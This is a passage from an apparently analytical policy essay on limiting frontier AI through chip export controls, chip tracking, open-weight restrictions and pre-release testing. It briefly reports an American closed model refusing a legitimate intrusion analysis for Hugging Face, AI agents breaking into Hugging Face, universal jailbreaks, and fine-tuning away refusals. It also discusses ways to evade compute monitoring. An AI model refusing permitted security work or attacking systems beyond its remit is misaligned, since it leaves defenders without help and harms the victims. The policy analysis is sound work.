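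Memory is the tighter bottleneck for now. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume in November, although Huawei was shipping some without naming its source.

### What one large training run needs

Suppose a company wants to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in 100 days using Nvidia's B300, a current chip.

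1. With numbers stored in eight bits each, a B300 can do at most about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.
2. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. If they average a third of their maximum speed, each does 1.5 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.
3. A single chip would need 10²⁶ / (1.5 × 10¹⁵) = 6.7 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 770,000 days.
4. To finish in 100 days, the company needs about 7,700 chips.
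5. Each chip draws roughly 2 kilowatts once its share of the servers, network and cooling is included. The cluster therefore draws about 15 megawatts, as much as 12,000 or so American homes.

The same calculation for two weaker chips assumes 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and 1.5 for each Ascend.

| Chip | Maximum 8-bit operations per second | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 7,700 | 15 MW |
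| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 17,400 | 24 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 34,700 | 52 MW |

The Ascend figure is generous to Huawei, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's and its chips probably spend more time idle. At around $40,000 each, the B300s would cost a little over $300 million. A leading developer needs many more chips than this, since it also has to run experiments and serve customers.

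### Chips compared with enriched uranium

Making an advanced AI chip is in some ways harder than enriching uranium. About a dozen countries have built enrichment plants, but no country can make a leading AI chip without foreign suppliers. Chips are also physical objects with serial numbers, so an inspector can count them.

But AI chips are much more common than weapons material. The IAEA worries about as little as 8 kg of plutonium, and few businesses have any use for uranium enriched to 90 percent. Nvidia alone will sell an estimated 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, mostly for harmless work. A smuggler who diverted 7,700 of them would be taking about one in 770.

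The amount of plutonium that was enough for a bomb in 1945 is still enough today, whereas a sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency would cut the number of chips needed from 7,700 to about 1,300 after a year. Companies can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, which nobody can do with uranium.

The biggest difference is that people need chips in bulk only for training, and not to run a model that someone else has trained.

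### The American rules since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exports to China of chips above a certain performance level. It tightened the limits a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers. Since November 2023 the licence requirement has also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, had to remind exporters of this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In December 2024 the department also introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

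American policy then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made to comply with the earlier rules, and in July it reversed that decision. In January 2026 it agreed to consider exports of the more powerful H200 case by case, and it later approved ten Chinese buyers. By then the Chinese government was holding up sales. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, had not let them in. They have as much arithmetic power as 600,000 H100s, or about two-thirds of what Huawei's entire 2026 output will have. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to late October and then stopped shipping them.

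The newest rule, in force since 19 November, covers rented chips. Until then, a Chinese company could legally rent restricted chips in, say, Malaysia and train a model on them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone supplying chips to a data centre abroad to get a licence if they know the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, thinks these countries carry a higher than normal risk of diversion.

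The rule defines a significant volume by total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units, or about 750 H100s. At the speeds assumed above, a company renting that many would need more than six years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but less than eight months for 10²⁵. The limit is sensible because it stops the largest runs without affecting ordinary customers. A company could still try to rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres.

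The rule has other gaps. It exempts systems that recommend products or videos, although their chips can also train language models. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Despite these gaps, companies reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. Within weeks, companies had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business, according to a count reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

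### How many chips got through

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same arithmetic power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI compute there. The uncertainty range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips from both the exporting side and the Chinese side. For the exporting side, they added up the chips that indictments and news reports alleged had gone missing, then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of black-market dealers by a typical dealer's sales. The first method gave 530,000 chips and the second 700,000, which is fairly close for estimates of an illegal trade.

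Neither method is precise. Epoch AI assumes that investigators notice between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases make up nine-tenths of the publicly alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The dealer figures come from journalists and from CNAS (2025), an American think tank that found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces.

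Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis put the total higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That is about a million H100s, or up to 1.7 million H100-equivalents if most of the chips are newer. The servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost. A weaker part of their evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. This mismatch alone proves little, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them, so a server that passes through a third country counts in only one set of figures.

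These figures exclude rented chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that American companies sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent, but the share that Chinese customers use is unknown. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't find out that share unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. If Chinese developers rented even 5 percent of those 9 million, they would have access to 450,000, nearly as many as the estimate for smuggling.

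### What China makes itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. That is a quarter as many as Nvidia, but Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their combined computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million). Google's chips widen the American lead, adding 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

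Most of Huawei's chips also depend on memory that it will find hard to replace or that limits what the chips can do. Before the HBM controls took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. It divides Huawei's 2026 production as follows:

| Memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
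| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Logic dies are no longer Huawei's main problem. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would be able to process at least 45,000 advanced wafers (the discs from which dies are cut) a month by the end of 2025, and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of them to make millions of dies a month.

If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it would produce around 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as it could get at home would raise that to 11 percent and cost over $40 billion. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese factories, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, while Nvidia should be making nearly 100 million a year by 2028. Including Huawei's domestic rivals would not change the comparison much, because they compete for the same memory.

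### Have the controls worked?

The case that controls on AI chips have worked is about how much computing power China has. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Nvidia's best chip is about 7 times as fast at arithmetic as Huawei's, and that ratio should grow to 17.5 by next year.

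On this view, the controls work slowly by limiting everything an industry can do, including how many experiments it runs and how many customers it serves. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That is consistent with this view, although the reason may be that Chinese customers pay less.

Critics reply that the controls created a protected market for Huawei. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers now have more than half of China's AI chip market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told an interviewer in April that conceding that market was "a disservice to our country" (quoted in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, Technopolis News, 2026). Every Chinese developer that moves to Huawei's chips also finds faults in Huawei's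 software, which the company can then fix. In September Huawei said that its next Ascend chip would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

However, market share is a poor measure of how far Chinese chips have replaced foreign ones. Huawei can have half of a market that is short of chips and still not make enough. The chips waiting in Hong Kong are better evidence for the critics, because they show that Beijing will accept a shortage now to build up its own industry. The controls probably made Beijing more willing to do so, though China had been trying to become self-sufficient in chips for years before 2022.

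The strongest objection is that Chinese models are still close behind. With about seven times less compute and no copying, the formula for catching up gives a lag of around 13 months, but most measurements find two to ten months. Distillation, smuggling and renting could explain the difference. So the controls have limited the amount of AI China can run much more than the capability of its best model. They will probably help less in a campaign to keep a dangerous capability from China than in one to keep China from training and running as many frontier models as the United States.

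### Keeping track of chips

Governments could enforce any of these rules better if they knew where the chips were and who was using them. Some proposals for finding this out are much closer to ready than others.

A chip registry would work like the IAEA's material accounts. The manufacturer would record each chip's serial number and first buyer, and each owner would report when they sold, lost or scrapped it. Inspectors would then compare the records with what they found in data centres. Nvidia has already made a similar check at Megaspeed, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found only about 86,000. As with missing plutonium, the gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, but investigators can use it to decide where to look. Manufacturers already have most of the data, so a registry mainly needs a law that makes owners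 report.

Location checks would make it harder to lie to the registry about where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km from the server. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. Recent Nvidia chips already contain suitable keys, so the checks could begin with a software update. They work only while the owner keeps the chip connected, and a skilled thief might extract the key. They also don't stop an owner from renting out a chip remotely, because the chip stays where the owner says it is.

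To monitor who rents chips, governments have to rely on reports from cloud companies, and American law already goes some way towards requiring them. Under the licensing rule of January 2026, BIS asks exporters for a list of remote users connected with China and certain other countries, and expects the buyer to screen its customers. An independent laboratory must also test each shipment to confirm that the chips are the model the exporter declared. A customer can hide behind a shell company, but one that rents thousands of chips for months ought to attract attention. Extending the reporting requirement to every large customer, wherever the data centre is, would be a fairly small step.

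Satellite images can reveal the largest sites. A data centre that draws a gigawatt needs a big substation and rows of cooling units, and takes many months to build. But the run in the worked example drew 15 megawatts, which is ordinary for a commercial data centre. Detection from outside can therefore show how much a country is building, but it can't rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Huawei's systems are somewhat easier to spot because they use more power. The CloudMatrix 384 draws nearly four times as much as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware.

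Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre today if the owner let them in. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. Researchers have proposed that developers keep logs and saved copies of a model from different stages of training, so that inspectors can repeat a small part of the run and check that the result matches. A treaty that limits training would need this proposal most, but it is the least ready. No government has tried it on a rival's frontier model, and developers would worry about their trade secrets.

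### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also try to avoid detection by dividing training among several sites. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange their adjustments to the weights after every step. Each step takes seconds, so the chips need extremely fast connections. Instead, each site could train its own copy of the model for perhaps several hundred steps, after which the sites would average their changes and start again from the same weights. For a model with a trillion weights, each exchange means sending about 2 terabytes. That takes under three minutes on a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, which is tolerable if it happens every hour or two.

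In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this method to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 1,700 times less than the run in the worked example. Large companies have also trained single models across several of their own data centres, as Google did with its first Gemini Ultra, but they link them with private high-speed networks. Nobody has publicly shown that small, scattered sites can train a frontier model efficiently, though this may eventually become possible.

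Dividing the work among many sites defeats some checks more than others. If the company splits its 7,700 chips among 50 sites, each site draws about 300 kilowatts, about as much as a large supermarket, and no satellite will pick it out. But the company still has to buy 7,700 chips, so a registry would work as well as before. The November rule partly covers this case by adding together the compute of "linked data centers" that share work over a network. But a firm that hosts one site may not know about the other 49, so somebody would have to compare the reports from all 50.

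Smaller models and existing chips are harder to control. Anthropic has trained frontier models with well under 10²⁶ FLOP, and a 10²⁵ FLOP run needs only 770 B300s for 100 days. The smuggled chips alone could handle nearly 40 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Stopping all exports would not remove those chips, which should remain useful for several years.

Chip controls are a fairly strong demand for campaigns that want to delay the training of new frontier models. Few companies supply the chips, their governments can regulate them, and large purchases are visible. If the United States and its allies keep and enforce the controls, China probably can't match American compute before the 2030s. A criminal group is even less likely to acquire $300 million of chips and the staff to use them. But the controls do little to stop the use of existing models, because the same group can download one and run it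 on a few servers.

Delay would weaken a chip registry more than any other proposal for tracking chips. The world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Nvidia alone is adding 23 million in 2026. A registry that begins a year late would therefore start with about twice as many unrecorded chips.

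## Restricting open weights and testing models before release

Chip controls limit training, so they do little about a model its developer has already published. On 27 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte file.

Its release started a dispute in Washington in which people often conflated four demands: recalling weights that are already public, banning their use, banning publication, and requiring a test before publication. Governments could enforce some of these far more easily than others.

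### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor for suspicious requests, ban customers who misuse it, fix bypassed safeguards, or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options. People can share copies and run them on private machines that nobody monitors.

Users can also train away a model's built-in refusals. CAISI warns that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

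Some open-weight models rarely refuse potentially dangerous requests, even before anyone modifies them. The nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in areas of biology that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

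The safeguards on closed models fail too. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google. These are prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects. But those companies can fix their models for every user at once, while Z.ai cannot fix the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July and promised to release the weights on 27 July. The model ranked near the top of several public tests and cost much less than comparable American models, though Moonshot said it "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", as Lawfare reported.

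Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that American officials had considered four ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models a year earlier: a trade blacklisting, an official warning about Chinese developers, new supply-chain rules, and an order making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had blocked all four. Some of those colleagues had since left, and Kimi K3 revived interest in a ban.

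That week Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for companies that did this covertly on an industrial scale (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). Moonshot denied the accusation.

The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). An early copy has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, and PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* soon counted 77. Google and OpenAI joined after initially abstaining. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The letter did not mention China, although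 the officials' proposals were all about Chinese models. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* notes that nobody in Washington was then pushing to ban open weights as such.

Anthropic did not sign, and David Sacks accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

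Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for war or repression. That fear does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that its developer secretly gives to an army. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights increase this risk, but that banning American companies from using them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

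He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He said testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thought it might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons out of self-interest.

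The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising the New York Times, reports that senior administration officials had debated sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After the industry protested, they turned instead to making American models more competitive. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run open ones. Because both sides had money at stake, pointing out a speaker's commercial interest does little to settle the dispute.

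### Who gains from open weights

Competition is the broadest argument for open weights. A start-up or university can build on a published model without training its own or paying frontier prices. The savings can be large, but attackers benefit from them too. When AISI had models attack its simulated company network, a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

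Open weights also give users privacy and control. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and no supplier can change or retire the model. Some safety research, including work at AISI, requires researchers to examine and alter the weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

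The best security evidence for defenders of open weights comes from July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face asked an American closed model to analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards blocked the request as a suspected hacking attempt. Hugging Face instead did the analysis with GLM-5.2, running on its own machines, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The case shows that security teams sometimes need a model without strict filters. It doesn't show that everyone needs one, because a closed-model company could also give vetted security teams a less restricted version.

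Critics reply that attackers adapt faster than defenders. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. Amodei expects the imbalance to be worse in biology, where a sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a pandemic virus, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even if all went well.

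It is harder to say how much a published model adds to existing dangers. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, cites early work by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who found in 2024 that language models increased documented risks only very slightly. Models have improved enormously since then, so the finding is weak evidence about those of 2026. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biological and hacking tasks. The critics have the better argument on biology, because people can't be protected from a pathogen with a software update. The balance is less clear for hacking, because defenders can repair their systems.

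### Recalling weights, banning their use and banning publication

The five questions separate the four demands fairly cleanly.

| Question | Recall of published weights | Ban on use | Ban on publishing | Test before publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the act need something scarce? | No | Only at large scale | Yes, chips to train the model | Yes, chips to train the model |
| Who must comply? | Everyone with a copy | Every user, or a few large hosts | Every capable developer, in every country | Every capable developer, in every country |
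| Can others see a breach? | No | Rarely on private machines | Yes, at once | Yes, at once |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Yes, for a commercial host | No | Only if the model is closed |
| How long must the rule hold? | Indefinitely | As long as the model is useful | Until defences are ready | Until defences are ready |

A government cannot enforce a recall of open model weights, because a single surviving copy is enough to replace all the others. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and each has a 99.9 percent chance of deleting it when the government asks. The chance that all of them delete it is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000.

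A ban on use cannot be enforced against private users. Kimi K3 fits in the memory of about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which a criminal group could rent or buy without attracting attention. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* also concludes that an outright American ban would be unenforceable.

Large commercial hosts are much easier to regulate. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* recommends testing Chinese models and using the results to decide which ones American companies may host. The Commerce Department already has a suitable power, which it used in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky and in 2025 against Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. Moonshot also has some control over these hosts, because its licence requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above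 $20 million a year to have a separate agreement to offer Kimi K3.

Campaigns can keep demanding a rule for hosts because it applies to identifiable companies, which a regulator can force to comply. It could be a reasonable way to keep untested models out of government systems. It fails as protection against terrorists or criminals for the reason Amodei gave, and it takes cheap models away from honest businesses.

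A ban on publishing weights applies at the right time, before they can be copied, but it has to cover the developers of the best open models, most of whom are Chinese. An American ban alone would leave their models free to download. A ban that included China would buy time until a developer in a third country could afford to train an equally capable model and chose to publish it.

Such a ban would also cover a great many harmless models unless somebody could tell which ones were dangerous, and that requires a test.

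### What a required test would have to include

Governments can test new models quickly. CAISI (2026) and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it released the weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step attack on AISI's simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

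The testers also asked the models to produce working attacks on a browser engine. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. The results, which the institutes called preliminary, did not cover biology.

Even if Kimi K3 had done much better, neither institute could have stopped the release. A campaign should therefore ask for both a test and the power to delay publication. A fixed interval between a model's launch on its developer's servers and the release of its weights would give testers time. Moonshot chose to wait 11 days, and a law could require 30.

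Tests before release should reflect what people will be able to do with the published model. For a closed model, the developer's filters and monitoring are part of the product. For an open-weight model, testers should assume that users will remove the refusals and train the model further. Otherwise a dangerous model could pass because it refused the testers' requests.

Testing also requires a pass mark, which Amodei's post doesn't specify. If the law required developers to monitor every user, no open-weight model could pass, and the test would amount to a ban. Lambert warned in July that vague federal oversight could lead to such a ban. A regulator could instead assess how much a model adds to the dangerous capabilities people can already download. That is fairer to developers, since blocking a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already public. But successive models could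 each add little enough to pass while the total increase became large, so the law would also need an absolute limit for the worst capabilities, such as substantial help with a pandemic weapon.

Sacks derides mandatory testing as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei replies that he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. Exempting less capable models addresses much of the objection about cost, at least if the exemption doesn't depend on a fixed compute threshold.

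Campaigns can keep demanding that closed models be tested before release, because a regulator who discovers a problem late can still order the company to withdraw the model. For open weights, a required test only delays the spread of a dangerous capability until a developer not covered by the rule publishes a similar model. If a dangerous model passes the test by mistake, its release can't be undone.

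### Which testing rules exist

The European Union has the strongest law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order developers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). Developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce its most serious risks. AI Tech Connect's *What changes on 2 August 2026* explains that these duties, including adversarial testing, also apply to open-weight models.

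The European rules also apply to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and most of the companies affected are foreign. But developers do the testing themselves and don't need the Commission's approval before release. If officials find a problem after publication, an order to correct it won't change the copies people have already downloaded. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain, which found that the AI Office's planned staff and budget look inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

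American arrangements are voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They promised four layers of oversight: controls on what their models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

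In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the 31st and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will judge whether a company's controls work, which is a different question from whether a particular model is safe to publish. None of the four layers deals specifically with open weights, and no foreign developer has signed.

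A separate White House framework lets developers give the government a model to test for up to 30 days before launch, but it appears to leave out open-weight models, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering including open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Even if they were included, a voluntary scheme would do little about Chinese developers, who have no reason to seek Washington's favour.

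| Arrangement | Compulsory? | Includes open weights? | Reaches foreign developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they offer models in the EU |
| White House accord | No | No specific provision | No |
| White House testing framework | No | Apparently not | Not Chinese ones in practice |
| Chinese screening | Yes | If the developer offers the model to the public in China | Yes, on the same condition |

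China already screens models before developers offer them to its public. The screening mainly concerns political content and social stability, but the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models have to deal with the regulator that runs it. Adding tests for hacking and biological weapons would be easier than building a new system, and would reach developers that no American or European rule can stop from publishing. Persuading China to add them would take diplomacy rather than a campaign aimed at Congress.

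In the United States, the closest proposal to Amodei's demand is a state bill in Massachusetts. Anthropic backed a version that would require independent tests every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that fail to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. Tests every six months suit a closed model that its developer keeps updating, but open-weight models have to be tested before release, because a developer could train and publish one between two tests.

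### Training models that are safer to publish

Developers can also try to publish models that never learned the dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models given safeguards after training, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects.

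A filtered model could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The attempts to restore the knowledge also used little compute, up to about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. One B300 chip could do that in a little over two hours at the speed assumed in the previous section. A state or a rich criminal group could use far more, although it would also need to find suitable text. The models were also small, so the result may not hold for one with trillions of weights.

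Filtering is probably less useful against hacking than against biological weapons. Biological weapons are a fairly distinct subject, but much of the knowledge needed to repair software can also be used to attack it. Developers could hardly remove that knowledge without ruining the model's ability to program.

Amodei mentions another approach, modular training, on which Anthropic has worked with AE Studio. It aims to confine risky knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can leave out of the published version. He calls such methods promising, but that doesn't show that they work on frontier models. Companies also sell separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. These help an honest host, but an attacker can run the model without them.

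A campaign could ask that developers filter training data as a condition of publishing the most capable models. This would buy time, because filtering makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out. Developers would need to know the requirement well before the final test, since a company that discovers a problem only then may have to retrain the model from scratch.

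## Answering the objection that the genie is out of the bottle

Anyone who asks for limits on training or publishing AI models will hear that it is too late because the genie is out of the bottle. The objection is right about models people have already downloaded, but it is much weaker about models nobody has built yet, which are what many of the people asking for limits worry about most.

### Who makes the objection

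Dario Amodei, who heads a company that now wants a slowdown, made a prominent version of this objection early in 2026. He argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. If companies in democratic countries stopped, he argued, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody had a meaningful way to make them stop.

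Officials often describe AI development as a race. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, warned in January that America could lose its lead through too much "pessimism", as Bove (2026) reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun* reports that he put Chinese models "maybe" three to six months behind American ones while arguing for fewer rules at home.

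Commentators more often point to the models people can already download. Bret Swanson of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote in July that two new Chinese open models should jolt the United States out of its "fashionable AI fears" (*Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, 2026). In *OpenAI and Anthropic Both Lost Control of Their AI in July* (2026), the blogger Rachelandthecity describes keeping several open-weight models on a gaming PC, where they run without an internet connection. She accepts that AI may be extremely dangerous but thinks a push to stop developing it may be the wrong move.

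Some people who welcome open models aren't making this objection. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called models like Kimi "excellent" and wanted Washington to embrace them, according to *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). People who are glad these models have spread need a different answer, one that addresses whether the models are dangerous at all.

### Where the argument has a gap

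The objection is that nobody can recall published models, that developers will build more capable ones, which will spread whatever anyone does, and that restriction is therefore pointless.

The first claim is true, but it covers only published weights. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that an open-weight model cannot have a kill switch, whereas the American government used export controls to temporarily shut down Claude Fable 5, a closed model. Governments can also intervene before a release. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and approved customers one by one, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026).

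The first claim doesn't settle what its supporters should want. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that open weights risk making AI "ungovernable", but *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) also quotes him as surprised that the Chinese government still allows the publication of models as good as Kimi K3. If publication is irreversible, that is a reason to be careful about publishing the next model.

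The second claim combines two claims, that existing capabilities spread and that somebody will build the next one. The evidence for the first is good, since open-weight models have usually followed closed ones within two to ten months. But that lag is measured from when somebody has already built a capability, so it isn't evidence that somebody will build the next one. Followers who distil the leaders' models would also lose some of the help they get from them if the leaders slowed down.

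The fact that AI capabilities spread quickly doesn't mean they will spread whatever anyone does. That follows only if nobody can enforce a limit, a premise Amodei at least stated. The premise is too strong as long as training a frontier model takes thousands of chips from a few suppliers.
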